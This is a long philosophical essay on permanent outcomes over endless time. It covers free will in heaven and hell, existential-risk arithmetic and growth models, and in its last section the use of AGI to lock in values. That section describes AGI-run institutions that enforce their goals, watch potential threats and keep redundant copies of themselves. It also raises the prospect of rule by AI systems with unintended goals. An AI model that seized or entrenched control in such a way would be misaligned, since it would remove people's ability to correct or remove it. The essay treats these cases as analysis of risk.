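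Habit alone may not lower the risk fast enough to keep someone from ever going wrong. Suppose the odds against a wrongful choice start at 99 to 1, and each good choice adds one, making them 100 to 1 after the first. The chance of getting through N choices without a wrong one is 99/(99 + N), which is 50% after 99 choices and about one in 10,000 after a million. Given endless choices, the person is certain to go wrong eventually, even though each good choice makes the next one safer. If the gains compound instead, so that each good choice raises the odds by 1% of their current value, about 36% of people never go wrong. At 10%, about 90% never do. With compounding, most of the danger is in the early choices.

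Pawl and Timpe compare a drinker who has just become sober with one who has been sober for twenty years. The second has a much firmer hold on sobriety and can resist temptations that would defeat the first. Pawl and Timpe suggest that the blessed hold on to goodness so firmly that they cannot fall, yet can always come to hold it more firmly. Their inability to fall makes them safe, whereas a hold that merely grew firmer would do so only if the risk of falling shrank fast enough.

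The difference matters for a finite mind. A commenter on Pruss's post doubted that people in hell would have unlimited memory. Without it, they would eventually face the same offer remembering the same past, and they might repeat the same refusals forever. A mind with finitely many possible states can't keep growing firmer forever. If the chances of moving between those states are fixed, it either settles into states from which a wrongful choice can never follow or is certain to make one eventually, so it can stay safe forever only if its risk reaches exactly zero.

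It is hard to establish whether a person's character can bring the risk to zero. The nickel example is convincing for a healthy person in ordinary circumstances, but Pawl and Timpe assume that nobody is controlling that person's mind. Over a million years, a brain injury or a skilled manipulator might undo a character that could withstand any temptation. Good conduct does little to prevent either, so an immortal outside heaven would also need some other protection for their character, perhaps a technical way to keep their values from changing.

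Nagasawa, whose comparison of immortal and mortal lives came up earlier, and two colleagues objected to a similar theory by the philosopher James Sennett. They found it implausible that anybody dies with a character that makes evil choices impossible. Pawl and Timpe answer that purgatory could give people time to finish forming such a character. This is reasonable within Catholic teaching, but it extends the period in which something can still go wrong.

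The philosopher Michael Martin asks why God did not spare the world its horrors by creating people with perfect characters. Pawl and Timpe reply that those people would not be free, since they would have had no part in forming the characters that determined their choices. Augustine is less demanding, because he considers the inability to sin a gift. Pawl and Timpe allow for God's help but insist that the person must cooperate. In their account, heaven is safe only because its inhabitants earlier ran a real risk of going wrong, and presumably some people did go wrong.

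### The same argument about hell

If anyone who might fall is bound to do so given endless time, then anyone in hell who might repent should eventually repent and be released. Many defenders of eternal damnation say that the damned are in hell by their own free choice and that even God cannot guarantee that everyone will freely choose to leave. Reitan (2007), in *A Guarantee of Universal Salvation*, argues that God can guarantee this. To do so, God has to remove whatever ignorance and compulsion can be removed before salvation, then keep each person in existence and the offer of salvation open until they accept it.

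Reitan first argues that freely refusing union with God must involve chance, because someone who sees that union is better and isn't controlled by cravings has no reason to refuse it. He supposes for the sake of argument that the odds are even each time the person chooses. The person is then like a penny lying heads up in a box, with glue on the heads side. If someone keeps shaking the box, the penny will eventually land heads down and stick.

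He adds that the result holds for twelve billion people, even if each gets a real choice only once every five years. With even odds at each choice, there is a 50% chance that all twelve billion have accepted within about 170 years. He also considers a penny that sticks only after landing heads down twelve times in a row. That takes about 8,200 tosses on average, or 41,000 years at one toss every five years. Hell would then be temporary for everyone, though it would last very long for some.

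The reasoning is the same as in the argument that the blessed must fall, but the two arguments differ in which chance has a minimum above zero and which state people can leave.

| Yearly chance of falling from bliss | Yearly chance of leaving hell | Result over endless time |
|---|---|---|
| Stays above a floor | Stays above a floor | Everyone alternates for ever |
| Zero, or a finite total | Stays above a floor | Everyone ends in bliss |
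| Stays above a floor | Zero | Everyone ends in hell |
| Zero, or a finite total | Zero, or a finite total | Each person finally stays in one or the other |

The first row is the doctrine that Augustine attributed to Origen, and the second is Reitan's. Reitan also describes the third, in which a powerful Devil permanently traps anyone who commits a particular sin. Those who resist remain just as likely to commit it later, so even very wise people would eventually be unlucky and commit it. The last row includes the traditional view, on which nobody changes sides after the final judgment.

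Endless time therefore makes neither heaven nor hell more likely than the other. Anyone who uses it to predict one of them needs a separate reason to think that the chance of that outcome stays above some fixed minimum while the chance of the other does not.

The main objection to Reitan is that refusal may be habit-forming. If the chance of accepting starts at one half and halves with every refusal, about 29% of people never accept. The objection fits Pawl and Timpe's theory, since the process that makes virtue permanent could also make vice permanent. They themselves imagine a Satan who has freely become so vicious that he can no longer do anything good.

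Reitan replies that if refusals are random, a hardened character is just accumulated bad luck. A good God, he argues, would design people so that random choices did not form habits, though reasoned choices could still shape character. This gives him the asymmetry he needs, but only if people have a benevolent designer. Ordinary human habits don't work this way, since people become addicted to things they never had good reason to start.

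The philosopher Michael Murray objects that people who must keep choosing until they accept are never allowed to become what they have chosen to be. Each choice is free, but they have lost control over the kind of person they are. Pruss similarly worries that if each refusal makes acceptance less likely, some people may go on getting worse for ever. He thinks one merit of the traditional hell is that it stops this decline.

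### Whether an inevitable choice is free

Pruss accepts the arithmetic behind Reitan's guarantee but thinks it counts against endless second chances. He says that you were free to refuse on the day you kissed Jabba, but were never really free to go through eternity without kissing him. To someone who is set against God, union with God looks much like that kiss, so an offer that God repeats for ever almost entirely removes the freedom to refuse it.

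A choice can be free even if, over a long enough period, it was inevitable. Someone who drives every day for sixty years is almost certain to break a speed limit at some point, and is still responsible each time. Jabba's case is more troubling because he ignores every refusal and acts on the first acceptance. If that acceptance is also irrevocable, accepting once in an uncharacteristic moment overrides any number of considered refusals.

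Reitan's Devil raises the same difficulty, since his victims don't seem to have freely chosen damnation. Reitan answers that people stay permanently in heaven and hell for different reasons. Those who reach God finally know what is best and have no reason to leave, so their freedom is complete. The Devil can keep people in hell only through deception or compulsion. This is a good reason to think that staying in heaven could be free, provided there is one supreme good that everyone would recognise on meeting it. It gives less support to the idea that people who got there through a random acceptance did so freely. Reitan concedes that it is implausible to see freedom as partly random, but he attributes this view to his opponents, who need it to explain how anyone could refuse for ever.

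In *An offer we can't refuse*, McAllister tries to guarantee repentance without relying on luck. He proposes a remedial hell in which continued rebellion makes people more and more miserable, until their own choices have made them certain to repent. He regards the repentance as free because they did enough to shape the character that produced it. This is Pawl and Timpe's mechanism in reverse, since past conduct raises the chance of release to 100%. But torturers also extract confessions by increasing misery, and it is hard to see repentance as fully free when someone else designed the misery to produce it.

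Both theories assume that a person can be free now because of choices they made earlier, when they had alternatives. Matheson (2017), in *Tracing and heavenly freedom*, calls Pawl and Timpe's use of this idea untenable and proposes that the blessed are able to sin after all. Kittle, in *Heavenly freedom, derivative freedom, and the value of free choices*, finds Matheson's argument inconclusive but thinks a stronger version succeeds. Pawl and Timpe could still rely on their claim that the blessed choose freely among good things. If the blessed can sin, the argument from endless time applies again unless something else explains why they never do. Being able to sin does not imply any fixed chance of sinning, but that alone does not explain why the chance would stay at zero.

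Pruss suggested in reply to a comment that a morally perfect Hutt could promise never to ask again. That would make a refusal final and respect the person who gave it. But it would also leave anyone who later changed their mind with no way out, even if their state was worse than not existing.

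## A civilisation that faces risk every century

A civilisation can outlast all its members, because new people replace those who die. But a nuclear war, an engineered pandemic or a technology that nobody has invented yet could end it all at once. Philosophers call this *existential risk*, the chance of extinction or of anything else that permanently destroys humanity's potential, such as an irreversible collapse or an inescapable dystopia. A single person might become so good that they could never choose wrongly, but existential risk depends on what billions of people do. For a civilisation to last, this risk has to keep falling from one century to the next, even as people invent new dangers.

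### The arithmetic of a billion years

In *Mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, the philosopher David Thorstad examines a claim Nick Bostrom made in 2013. If a billion people lived on Earth at any one time for the next billion years, there would be more than 10^16 future lives. Lowering the chance of an existential catastrophe by a millionth of a percentage point, or one in 100 million, would then save over 100 million lives on average.

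Thorstad replies that the change isn't tiny. If the risk is r in every century, the cumulative risk over N centuries is 1 − (1 − r)^N. A billion years is ten million centuries. For humanity to have even a one in 100 million chance of lasting that long, (1 − r)^10,000,000 must equal 10^(−8), so r must be about 1.84 in a million. Thorstad gives 1.6 in a million, but that figure corresponds to a one in ten million chance. Many of the people he is arguing with think the present risk is above 10% a century. That risk would have to fall more than 50,000-fold and stay that low for ten million centuries.

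The calculation is right for a constant risk, but Bostrom's reduction looks so hard only because a high constant risk leaves almost no chance of a long future. Suppose instead that humanity has a 1% chance of lasting a billion years if it gets through this century. Cutting this century's risk by one in a million then raises the chance of lasting a billion years by one in 100 million, which is all that Bostrom described. The difficulty of his reduction therefore depends on the risk after this century.

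### What high risk does to the value of the future

Thorstad makes a related argument about the value of preventing a catastrophe now. Suppose each century that humanity survives has the same value, v, and each century carries the same risk, r. Removing this century's risk entirely would save humanity with probability r. The future saved would be worth v × (1 + (1 − r) + (1 − r)² + …), which equals v/r. The expected benefit is therefore r × v/r, which equals v, the value of one century.

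A higher risk makes a rescue more likely to be needed, but it shortens the future that the rescue saves by the same factor, so the size of the risk cancels out. At a constant risk of one in six per century, a civilisation that survives this century can expect only five more. People who think the risk is high and will stay high therefore have no reason to think the far future is worth much, because on their view it will probably never happen.

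Most of those who rate the present risk as high believe that humanity is living through a *time of perils*, a period of unusually high existential risk that will end if people survive it. The next table shows the value of removing this century's risk on this view, measured in centuries as good as this one. The risk starts at one in six per century.

| Risk per century after the perils | If the perils end after this century | If they last twenty centuries |
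|---|---|---|
| Still 1 in 6 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 in 100 | 17 | 1.5 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1,700 | 53 |
| 1 in a million | 167,000 | 5,200 |

Reducing the risk to 1% a century would be a great achievement, but it would raise the benefit to only 17 centuries. If the reduction took two thousand years, the benefit would be hardly greater than if the risk never fell. The far future dominates the calculation only if the risk soon becomes extremely low and stays there.

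### Risk that keeps falling

The philosopher Toby Ord accepts that a constant risk is eventually fatal. In *The Precipice* (2020), he points out that with a 1% risk each century, humanity would last another 100 centuries on average, about 5% of the time it has already survived. His goal is *existential security*, in which existential risk is low and stays low. The risk does not have to reach zero. If it started at 1% and fell by a tenth every century, to 0.9%, then 0.81% and so on, humanity would have about a 90% chance of never suffering an existential catastrophe.

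Ord's own estimate of the risk for the coming century is one in six, much higher than 1%. If that risk halved every century, the risks would add up to one third, and the chance of escaping for ever would be about 70%. If it fell by only a tenth every century, the chance would be about 17%.

Ord compares the total risk to a budget that people must spread over the whole future. He thinks keeping within it might not take more and more effort, because some work, such as building an institution to manage these dangers or understanding them better, protects many centuries at once. He adds that there may be only so many dangerous technologies to invent. That would limit the new dangers, though people would still have to control the old technologies for as long as anyone knew how to build them.

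If the future is finite, a constant risk would also do, provided it was low enough.

### Not knowing the rate

Thorstad's formula also treats the risk as known. Someone might think the risk is constant but equally likely to be 1% or one in a billion per century. Humanity would have practically no chance of lasting a million centuries at the first rate and a 99.9% chance at the second, so that person should put the overall chance at about 50%.

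Uncertainty about the rate makes long survival much more likely than the average rate suggests, because the low rate accounts for nearly all the long futures. Averaging the two rates first gives about 0.5% a century, and at that constant rate the chance of lasting a million centuries has more than 2,000 zeros after the decimal point, which is far too low.

The same thing happens if someone knows nothing about the rate and considers every constant value between 0 and 1 equally likely. The chance of surviving n centuries is then 1/(n + 1). This person expects a 50% risk in the first century, yet gives humanity about a one in ten million chance of lasting a billion years. That is ten times the chance under a known, constant risk of 1.84 in a million per century. Extinction is still certain eventually, because the hazard in century n is 1/(n + 1), and these hazards sum to infinity.

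None of this makes anyone safer. In the example with two rates, the person can be only as confident of a long future as they are in the low rate, and they need some reason for that confidence.

Evidence about this century does little to narrow estimates of risk over longer periods. In a 2026 preprint, Sepulveda-Jimenez estimated the chance that civilisation will collapse beyond recovery within 1,000 years, using three models of how the risk changes. The first includes a time of perils. The second moves civilisation through a series of stages in which several dangers compete. In the third, the risk depends on how technological capabilities and governance develop. All three use forecasts of human extinction by 2100 from a large forecasting tournament, but their median estimates ranged from about 1% to about 49%, a wider spread than the uncertainty within any single model. The forecasts could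 not resolve this disagreement, partly because they concern extinction, and the data did not show how the chance of extinction relates to the chance of collapse.

Even the starting level of risk is disputed. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) reports that the tournament's superforecasters, who have strong prediction records, put the chance of extinction before 2100 from causes other than engineered pandemics at 0.9%. That is far below Ord's one in six, though his figure also covers other catastrophes. The paper assumes that the time of perils has a constant chance of ending each year, through some other collapse or an economic transformation. A modeller can choose almost any such assumption, so a forecast over thousands of years can be no more reliable than its explanation of why the risk should fall.

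### Why richer people buy more safety

Carl Shulman, quoted in *Time of perils*, expects the risk to approach zero within a few centuries if civilisation survives, partly because wealth and technology will protect people from natural disasters. The risk could also fall if one set of institutions became permanent (lock-in) and kept all dangerous technologies under control.

Economists have worked out a different explanation in more detail. Aschenbrenner (2019), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, starts from a trade-off between consumption and safety. The hazard rate is

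hazard = k × C^ε / H^β

Here C is total consumption and H is total safety goods, such as pollution control and treaties against the spread of nuclear weapons. The exponent ε measures how strongly consumption raises the risk, β measures how strongly safety goods lower it, and k is a constant. Aschenbrenner uses totals because the danger of a nuclear winter, for example, depends on the total number of weapons, not the number per person.

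If people always devote the same share of their resources to safety, C and H grow together. Doubling both multiplies the hazard by 2^(ε − β). In Aschenbrenner's simulation ε is 0.4 and β is 0.3, so the hazard would rise by about 7% with every doubling, without limit. He suspects that ε really is larger than β, because the risk seems to have grown over the past century even though spending on preventing such catastrophes rose from almost nothing.

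But as people get richer, they have reason to spend a larger share of their income on safety. Economists often assume that the benefit of an extra dollar of consumption is proportional to C^(−γ), where C is consumption and γ measures how quickly the benefit falls as consumption rises. Suppose γ is 1.5 and someone's consumption quadruples. An extra dollar is then worth an eighth as much to them as before. Giving up 1% of their consumption now means giving up four times as many dollars, but it hurts only half as much. Being alive is worth at least as much to them as before, so they will give up a larger share of their income to avoid the same risk of death.

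This doesn't require people to care about the distant future. The people in the model discount the future (by 2% a year in the simulation) and buy safety mainly for their own sake. Early on, when they are poor, they accept new dangers in return for growth. Later they shift workers and scientists into safety, and the hazard falls. This rise and fall in the hazard is called an existential risk Kuznets curve, after the economist Simon Kuznets, who proposed a similar curve for inequality.

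Whether the hazard falls fast enough depends on ε, β and γ. Leaving out borderline cases, the possibilities are these.

| Effect of consumption on risk | Fixed share for safety | Best policy, γ below 1 | Best policy, γ above 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weaker than the effect of safety | Survival possible | Survival possible | Survival possible |
| Somewhat stronger | Catastrophe certain | Catastrophe certain | Survival possible |
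| Much stronger | Catastrophe certain | Catastrophe certain | Catastrophe certain |

In the bottom row, the world is too fragile for research to keep up. A growing population increases both the danger and the number of people who can work on safety. If population grows by n a year, the larger scale of the economy adds (ε − β) × n to the growth rate of the hazard. Even if nearly everyone works on safety, research can subtract at most β × R × n, where R is the percentage by which output per person eventually rises when the population grows by 1%. Catastrophe is therefore certain if

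(ε − β)/β > R

Estimates of R range from about 0.5 to 2. At the low end, with ε at 0.4, survival is possible if β is 0.3 but impossible if β is 0.25. Nobody has measured these numbers nearly that precisely, and Aschenbrenner found no good data on safety spending.

He calls this case "surprisingly possible" but sets it aside, partly because nothing anyone did would then affect the outcome. That is a reasonable way to decide what to do, but it doesn't make the case less likely. People in such a world could contain the risk only by consuming less and less, until life was so miserable that extinction would be preferable. This hellish state would last for as long as they kept the risk down.

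### How fast the risk would fall

Aschenbrenner later rewrote the model with the economist Philip Trammell. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, concede that people have mostly asserted the time of perils hypothesis without a strong defence, and they offer a simpler argument for it. The hazard rate is now

hazard = k × A^α × x^β

A is the level of technology, measured by the most people could consume, and x is the share of that maximum they actually consume. They give up the rest for safety, either by paying for protection or by banning risky kinds of production. If x stays the same, the hazard rises with technology. Trammell and Aschenbrenner assume that β is greater than α, so people can always lower the hazard by holding consumption steady and putting all further growth into safety.

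At first x is 1, and the hazard rises with technology. Once people are rich enough, they give up consumption until the benefit of consuming 1% more equals the harm from the added risk. The benefit is proportional to C^(1 − γ), and the harm is proportional to the hazard times the value of civilisation's future.

When γ is above 1, there is a ceiling on how good life can get, so the discounted value of the future levels off. For the benefit and the harm to stay equal, the hazard must shrink in proportion to C^(1 − γ). Consumption grows by a steady percentage each year, so the hazard falls by a steady percentage and its total over all time is finite. If γ is 1, the hazard falls in proportion to 1/t, so its total is infinite and catastrophe is certain eventually. If γ is below 1, the hazard levels off above zero. In this model, people can survive for ever only if γ is above 1, as most estimates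 suggest it is.

In the paper's simulation, α is 1, β is 2, γ is 1.5 and technology advances by 2% a year. The simulation begins in 1949, when a nuclear war between superpowers first became possible. The simulated hazard is about 0.1% a year now, peaks at just under 0.18% around 2049, and then declines. This gives humanity about a 65% chance of never suffering a catastrophe from now on. Trammell and Aschenbrenner chose some of these values to match common estimates and others to make the curve easy to see, so the 65% is only illustrative.

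In the long run the hazard falls by only 0.4% a year, which halves it about every 170 years, and more than nine-tenths of the total risk comes after the peak. People also give up more and more of their potential consumption for safety. The share they keep falls by at least 1.2% a year, so two centuries after the peak they would be giving up over 90% of what they could consume. They would still get richer, because technology grows faster than the share shrinks, but no society has ever given up so much of its potential income for safety.

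With these values, each tenfold cut in the hazard requires technology to advance about 100,000-fold. The hazard would take about 2,800 years after the peak to fall to 1.84 in a million per century, while technology advanced by a factor of more than 10^24. Held constant, that risk would give a one in 100 million chance of lasting a billion years. It is hard to believe an economy could grow that much. If growth stopped sooner, the hazard would stop falling too, and catastrophe would again be certain in the end. The result depends heavily on γ. If γ were 3, a tenfold cut in the hazard would need only a hundredfold advance in technology.

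### Why faster growth might help

Trammell and Aschenbrenner argue that when dangerous technology creates the risk, slowing its development usually increases the cumulative risk. Suppose people have to pass through a stage of technology in which the risk is 0.2% a year. The cumulative risk is 33% if this takes 200 years, but 18% if they move twice as fast and it takes 100. Faster growth may bring a dangerous stage forward, so the yearly risk can rise at first even though the total risk has fallen.

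Stopping growth altogether is eventually fatal, because the hazard then stays above zero for ever. Trammell and Aschenbrenner imagine a shock that returns the world to 1924. The risk may have been much lower then, but people would have to live through the twentieth century's nuclear standoffs again, and if such shocks happened often enough, one of the standoffs would end in catastrophe. Aschenbrenner (2020) warned that even a short period of stagnation could substantially harm humanity's prospects. In *Securing posterity*, an article for general readers in Works in Progress, he wrote that "it is stagnation that is risky and it is growth that leads to safety".

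If policy is good, faster growth also helps because people who expect a richer future have more to lose, so they start paying for safety earlier.

The gain can be modest. In the simulation, suddenly advancing technology by ten years today raises the chance of survival by about 0.7 percentage points. The argument also applies only to growth across the board. Trammell and Aschenbrenner accept that it might be better to speed up vaccines and hold back the tools for engineering pathogens, and say their result is not an argument against regulating risky technologies.

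They also consider that the danger may lie in developing a technology rather than having it. Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn, one of which might destroy whoever draws it. If each draw carries the same risk whenever it happens, drawing faster doesn't change the total risk, and only stopping would lower it. If several draws at once are more dangerous than the same draws in sequence, faster growth raises the total risk.

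Good policy can make speed less harmful, because some precautions cover many experiments at once. Monitoring wastewater for new diseases, for example, protects against every biological experiment under way, whereas each laboratory must buy its own safety equipment.

In *Existential Risk and Growth*, a newer version of the paper, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) conclude that the growth rate with the lowest total risk is typically above zero and may easily be high. According to a passage quoted in 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), faster growth may become more dangerous beyond some limit, but the safest rate remains above zero as long as existing technology poses any risk. On this view, the worst choice is to stop at a dangerous level of technology, and how fast to grow depends on unknown facts about future experiments.

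### Whether safety can be bought

Everything so far depends on people being able to turn money into safety. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, points out that nobody has measured how much safety research lowers the risk from advanced AI, and uses a forecasting group's judgements instead. In Gan's scenario, a regulator wants to cap the monthly risk of catastrophe without letting a rival overtake the leading company. Without protection, the final model would carry about 57 times the permitted risk, so safety research would have to halve the risk nearly six times. This would take about 17 months if the company used all its computing power, and the company has at most 30. If safety research were less than 57% as productive as Gan assumes, no policy could achieve both goals.

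Trammell and Aschenbrenner's β has the same problem. They assume β exceeds α because otherwise people could avoid catastrophe only by letting consumption fall to zero. That is a reason to study the case where safety works, but it isn't evidence that safety works.

*Summary* (Harris, 2023) reports Thorstad's objection to the earlier version, which was that technology, not consumption, drives the worst risks. People who bought fewer cars and holidays would be no safer from someone who knew how to make a deadly virus. Trammell and Aschenbrenner believe their newer version survives this criticism because the hazard now depends directly on technology. That answers only part of the objection, because people in the model can still lower the danger from any technology, however advanced, by giving up enough consumption. It isn't obvious that real people could do this once dangerous knowledge had spread.

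### Bad policy and rivalry

The models also assume that somebody makes sensible choices on behalf of everyone. Trammell and Aschenbrenner consider a case without such choices, in which safety measures improve on a fixed schedule whatever happens to technology, and the hazard from a given level of technology falls as 1/(1 + t)². If technology grows as the square root of 1 + t, the total hazard over all time is finite and about 14% of such civilisations survive for ever. If technology grows faster, as (1 + t)^1.5, safety does not keep up, so the total hazard is infinite and none survive.

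Actual policy is probably far from optimal. Trammell and Aschenbrenner cite a study arguing that governments do much less about existential risk than an ordinary cost-benefit analysis would justify. Rivalry between countries is one likely cause. A participant in *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, an online discussion of the early model, argued that however rich countries become, they will spend on weapons and dangerous technology because they fear conquest. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) also notes that a lack of coordination could keep risk from falling.

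The harm from this depends on the kind of failure. Suppose a government counts only a tenth of the loss from a catastrophe, because most of the victims would live elsewhere. With the values in the simulation, it would tolerate about six times as much risk each year once it had begun to make sacrifices for safety. The risk would still fall by the same percentage a year, so humanity could survive for ever, though its chances would be much worse. If fear of falling behind instead stops every country from giving up anything for safety, x stays at 1, the hazard grows as fast as technology does, and catastrophe is certain.

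### A discovery that anyone could use

In both versions the hazard changes smoothly, which gives people time to respond, but a single discovery could change it abruptly. *Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations* (2017) models a technology so destructive that civilisation ends the first time anyone uses it. The yearly risk is then roughly the number of people with access multiplied by each person's yearly chance of using it. If a million people had access and each had a one in a billion chance of using it each year, the risk would be 0.1% a year, which is also today's risk in Trammell and Aschenbrenner's simulation.

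Such a civilisation can expect to survive for less time if access spreads. If it has an even chance of lasting 600 years with a fixed number of users, it has an even chance of lasting only about 190 years when that number grows by 1% a year. To survive for ever, people would have to reduce the chance of use per person faster than access spread, and fast enough to keep the total risk over all time finite. Economic growth may help by paying for better detection and defences, but it also makes laboratory equipment cheaper and available to more people.

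There might be some discoveries that no precaution could make safe. If humanity faced just one, with a 10% chance of killing everyone, the chance of survival in the simulation would fall from 65% to about 59%. If such discoveries kept coming, each with the same chance of disaster, humanity could survive only by giving up the search.

### Futures worse than extinction

Even if all these assumptions hold, the models show only that one kind of disaster could become rare. Trammell and Aschenbrenner define a catastrophe as extinction or an equally complete and permanent loss of human welfare. In Aschenbrenner's first version, welfare after a catastrophe is zero for ever. Neither model includes a future in which most people's lives are worse than not existing, and Aschenbrenner explicitly excludes the irreversible spread of global authoritarianism. Thorstad's calculation treats every century that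 humanity survives as a good one. Ord's definition of existential risk does include permanent dystopias, but the total risk could be low even as dystopias make up a growing share of it.

For a civilisation, as for a person who no longer ages, extinction and a permanent hellish state are competing risks. Suppose the yearly risk of falling into such a state is one in a million. If the risk of extinction stayed at 0.1% a year, extinction would almost always come first, and the chance of ending in hell would be about 0.1%. If the risk of extinction instead fell as it does in the simulation, while the risk of hell stayed the same, about 65% of civilisations would escape extinction, and most of those would enter the hellish state within a million years. The overall chance of hell would be about 41% by then, and would rise to 65% over endless time. If the risk of hell also fell by 0.4% a year from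 now on, the total chance of ever entering it would be only about 0.02%.

Wealth might not reduce that second risk. In the models, people pay for safety because they value their own lives, and they pay more as they get richer. This gives them a reason to prevent a hell they would live in themselves, but much less reason to protect prisoners, conquered peoples or copied minds, who would suffer while those paying for safety lived comfortably.

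Some protections against extinction might also make a hellish future more likely. To stop anyone from ever using a civilisation-ending technology, a government might have to watch everybody indefinitely. If that government were or became cruel, its victims would find it very hard to remove, and by preventing extinction, it would prolong their suffering.

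## Values preserved by machines that correct their errors

A cruel government that watched everyone could prolong suffering only while it lasted, and no government so far has lasted forever. Rulers die, and their successors want different things. Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argued in *AGI and Lock-in* (2022) that artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do any mental work a person can, could change this. They think people could use AGI to preserve a set of values exactly and build institutions that pursue those values for millions of years, and plausibly trillions. They claim only that such lock-in is feasible, and leave open whether it is likely or desirable. The philosopher William MacAskill's essay *Persistent Path-Dependence* (Forethought, 2025) builds on their work and argues that arrangements of this kind could well begin this century.

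### How an institution could outlast everyone

Readers of a written constitution have to guess what its drafters would have said about cases they never imagined, whereas a stored mind could answer directly. MacAskill describes an AGI that controls the army and the police and has the goal of enforcing a constitution. Its owners keep copies of it in several places. To check whether the working systems still have their original goals, they load a stored copy of the original and consult it. He compares this to calling up the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton instead of leaving the American constitution to the Supreme Court.

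Finnveden and colleagues consider an institution that already has undisputed military and economic power. AI systems could do all its work, so it would not depend on officials with their own wishes. It could build enough loyal systems to outnumber everyone else, and watch anybody who might become a threat. It could recover from any local disaster by keeping spare copies of everything it needs across the Earth, and later across other planets. They think only a more powerful alien civilisation, the exhaustion of usable resources, or a universe-wide physical event could end it.

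World government isn't strictly necessary. In his Forethought essay, MacAskill suggests that two rival countries could have AGI systems enforce a treaty between them, provided each could inspect the other's machines. The distribution of power could also stay fixed if defence became permanently much easier than attack, as it might between distant star systems.

This assumes that people can learn to give an AGI the goals they intend, which nobody yet knows how to do reliably. Finnveden and colleagues suspect that enough time and effort would solve the problem. They expect rule by machines with unintended goals, which would not be a return to ordinary politics, if nobody solves it and people keep building more capable systems.

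### A petabyte for a billion years

A reader of *AGI and Lock-in* objected that any fixed amount of redundancy must eventually fail, and asked how much extra storage a petabyte of data would need to keep the chance of any error below 1% over a billion years.

One of the three replied with a worked example. In ordinary computer memory, a bit has about a 1.5 in 100 billion chance of flipping on a given day, so it has only a 0.4% chance of going a billion years without flipping. But if the owners store several copies of each bit and reset them all once a day to the majority value, an error lasts only if most of the copies flip on the same day.

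| Copies of each bit | Flips needed on the same day | Expected lasting errors per petabyte in a billion years |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | about 2 million |
| 5 | 3 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 7 | 4 | 5 in 10^15 |

The reply stopped at five copies, which give the petabyte a 99.99% chance of staying perfect. It then allowed for accidents such as a smashed drive or a mistaken deletion. If each of five sites has a 0.1% chance per day of losing its data, and staff replace whatever is lost within a day, there is a 99.96% chance that the five sites will never all lose their data at once in a billion years. Keeping five copies at each of the five sites takes 25 petabytes of storage.

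This doesn't refute the objection, because with five copies of each bit, the chance of an error over a trillion years is about 9%, and it keeps rising after that. But adding two more copies cuts the chance over the same period to about five in a trillion. If the owners keep adding copies, even if the number grows only as the logarithm of time, failure need not ever become certain.

The reader then asked whether a civilisation that spent 24/25 of its storage on redundancy would lose out to rivals that didn't. The answer was that only a few crucial files, such as the minds of the decision-makers, need this much protection. Random errors might also split an institution into quarrelling factions, so even rulers who didn't mind their values drifting would have reason to prevent such errors.

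That seems right about storage, but the figures hold only if maintenance never lapses and no single cause destroys all five sites at once.

### Copies that make the same mistake

An institution also has to apply its values, and its AI systems' goals might change as the systems learn about the world. Human values are spread over many habits, intuitions and ways of thinking, and an AGI's might be too. If so, designers couldn't protect its values just by preserving a file, as they could if its goals were stored separately from the rest of its mind.

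Comparing copies would help here as well. If each of eleven copies had an independent 1% chance of misjudging a case, the chance that most of them would misjudge it is about one in two billion. But copies of one mind do not err independently, and an argument that fools one will probably fool them all.

Another reader gave the example of a civilisation committed to producing as much pleasure as possible. One of its AIs finds a seemingly convincing argument that a new design would yield twice as much pleasure from the same resources. The argument seems convincing because of a flaw that every AI in the civilisation shares, and the new design actually produces something other than pleasure. Error correction cannot detect this common-mode failure in the reasoning, because no bit has flipped and all the copies agree.

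The reply was that a civilisation that wanted to get things right could repeat its reasoning under many conditions and have many different minds review it. One that only wanted to stay the same could forbid all its systems to do anything resembling philosophy, though the person replying thought this was a bad idea. The reader pointed out that new technology raises its own philosophical questions. They also thought the value lost through lock-in mattered more than whether lock-in was feasible, since the only workable method might throw away 99% of the future's potential value.

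The objection applies more strongly to preserving subtle values than crude ones. A society devoted to a refined idea of happiness could abandon it because of one bad argument. A regime that cares only about staying in power, or about keeping certain people in pain, needs much less philosophy and loses little by forbidding it. If so, a hellish order may be somewhat easier to preserve than a good one.

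### Whether anything could be so stable

In *What We Owe the Future* (2022), MacAskill compared society to molten glass, which people can shape now but which may soon set. Crooked Timber's *On What we Owe the Future, Part 3* (2022) disputes that society is this malleable today, that people can shape its future values, and that history starts out malleable and later becomes rigid. Hanson, the economist who wrote about uploads, agrees with most of the book but disagrees with MacAskill about lock-in in Overcoming Bias' *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*.

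Hardly any social order has kept its values for even a thousand years, which gives doubters a good starting point. MacAskill answers in the Forethought essay that a roulette ball is also unpredictable until it drops into a slot. He thinks societies have kept changing because rulers died, could not choose their successors' values, and kept facing inventions, disasters and foreign rivals. Technology could remove each of these causes. Rulers might live indefinitely, design their successors, and reach a point where nothing important remains to be invented.

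A roulette ball settles because friction slows it down, but it is less clear that society has an equivalent. MacAskill's mechanisms could all exist and still fail together. If no social order can last, no good society is safe forever, but a hell that depends on a social order can't be permanent either.

The failure of past regimes is also only weak evidence against rare exceptions. In an online debate about immortal dictators, one participant worried that perhaps 2% of dictators could find a way to hold a country for more than a thousand years, and doubted that the historical record was extensive enough to rule this out. If 2% of future world governments could make themselves permanent, the chance that at least one of the first 34 would do so would be about 50%. When most regimes collapse quickly, more of them follow, which gives more chances for one to become permanent.

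### When the danger comes early

Lock-in changes how the risk of hell is spread over time. Suppose, for illustration, that each year the world has a 1% chance of settling into a good lasting state and a 0.1% chance of settling into a hellish one. The chance that hell comes first is 0.1/(0.1 + 1), or about 9%. On average, the world takes about 91 years to settle into one or the other. The table compares this world with one that never settles into a good state and has a one in a million chance each year of falling into a permanent hell. In the last column, the good state has a one in a billion chance each year of turning into hell.

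| Chance of being in permanent hell after | World never settles | World settles for good | World settles, but the good state can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 years | 0.01% | 6% | 6% |
| 1,000 years | 0.1% | 9% | 9% |
| 1 million years | 63% | 9% | 9% |
| 1 billion years | practically 100% | 9% | 67% |

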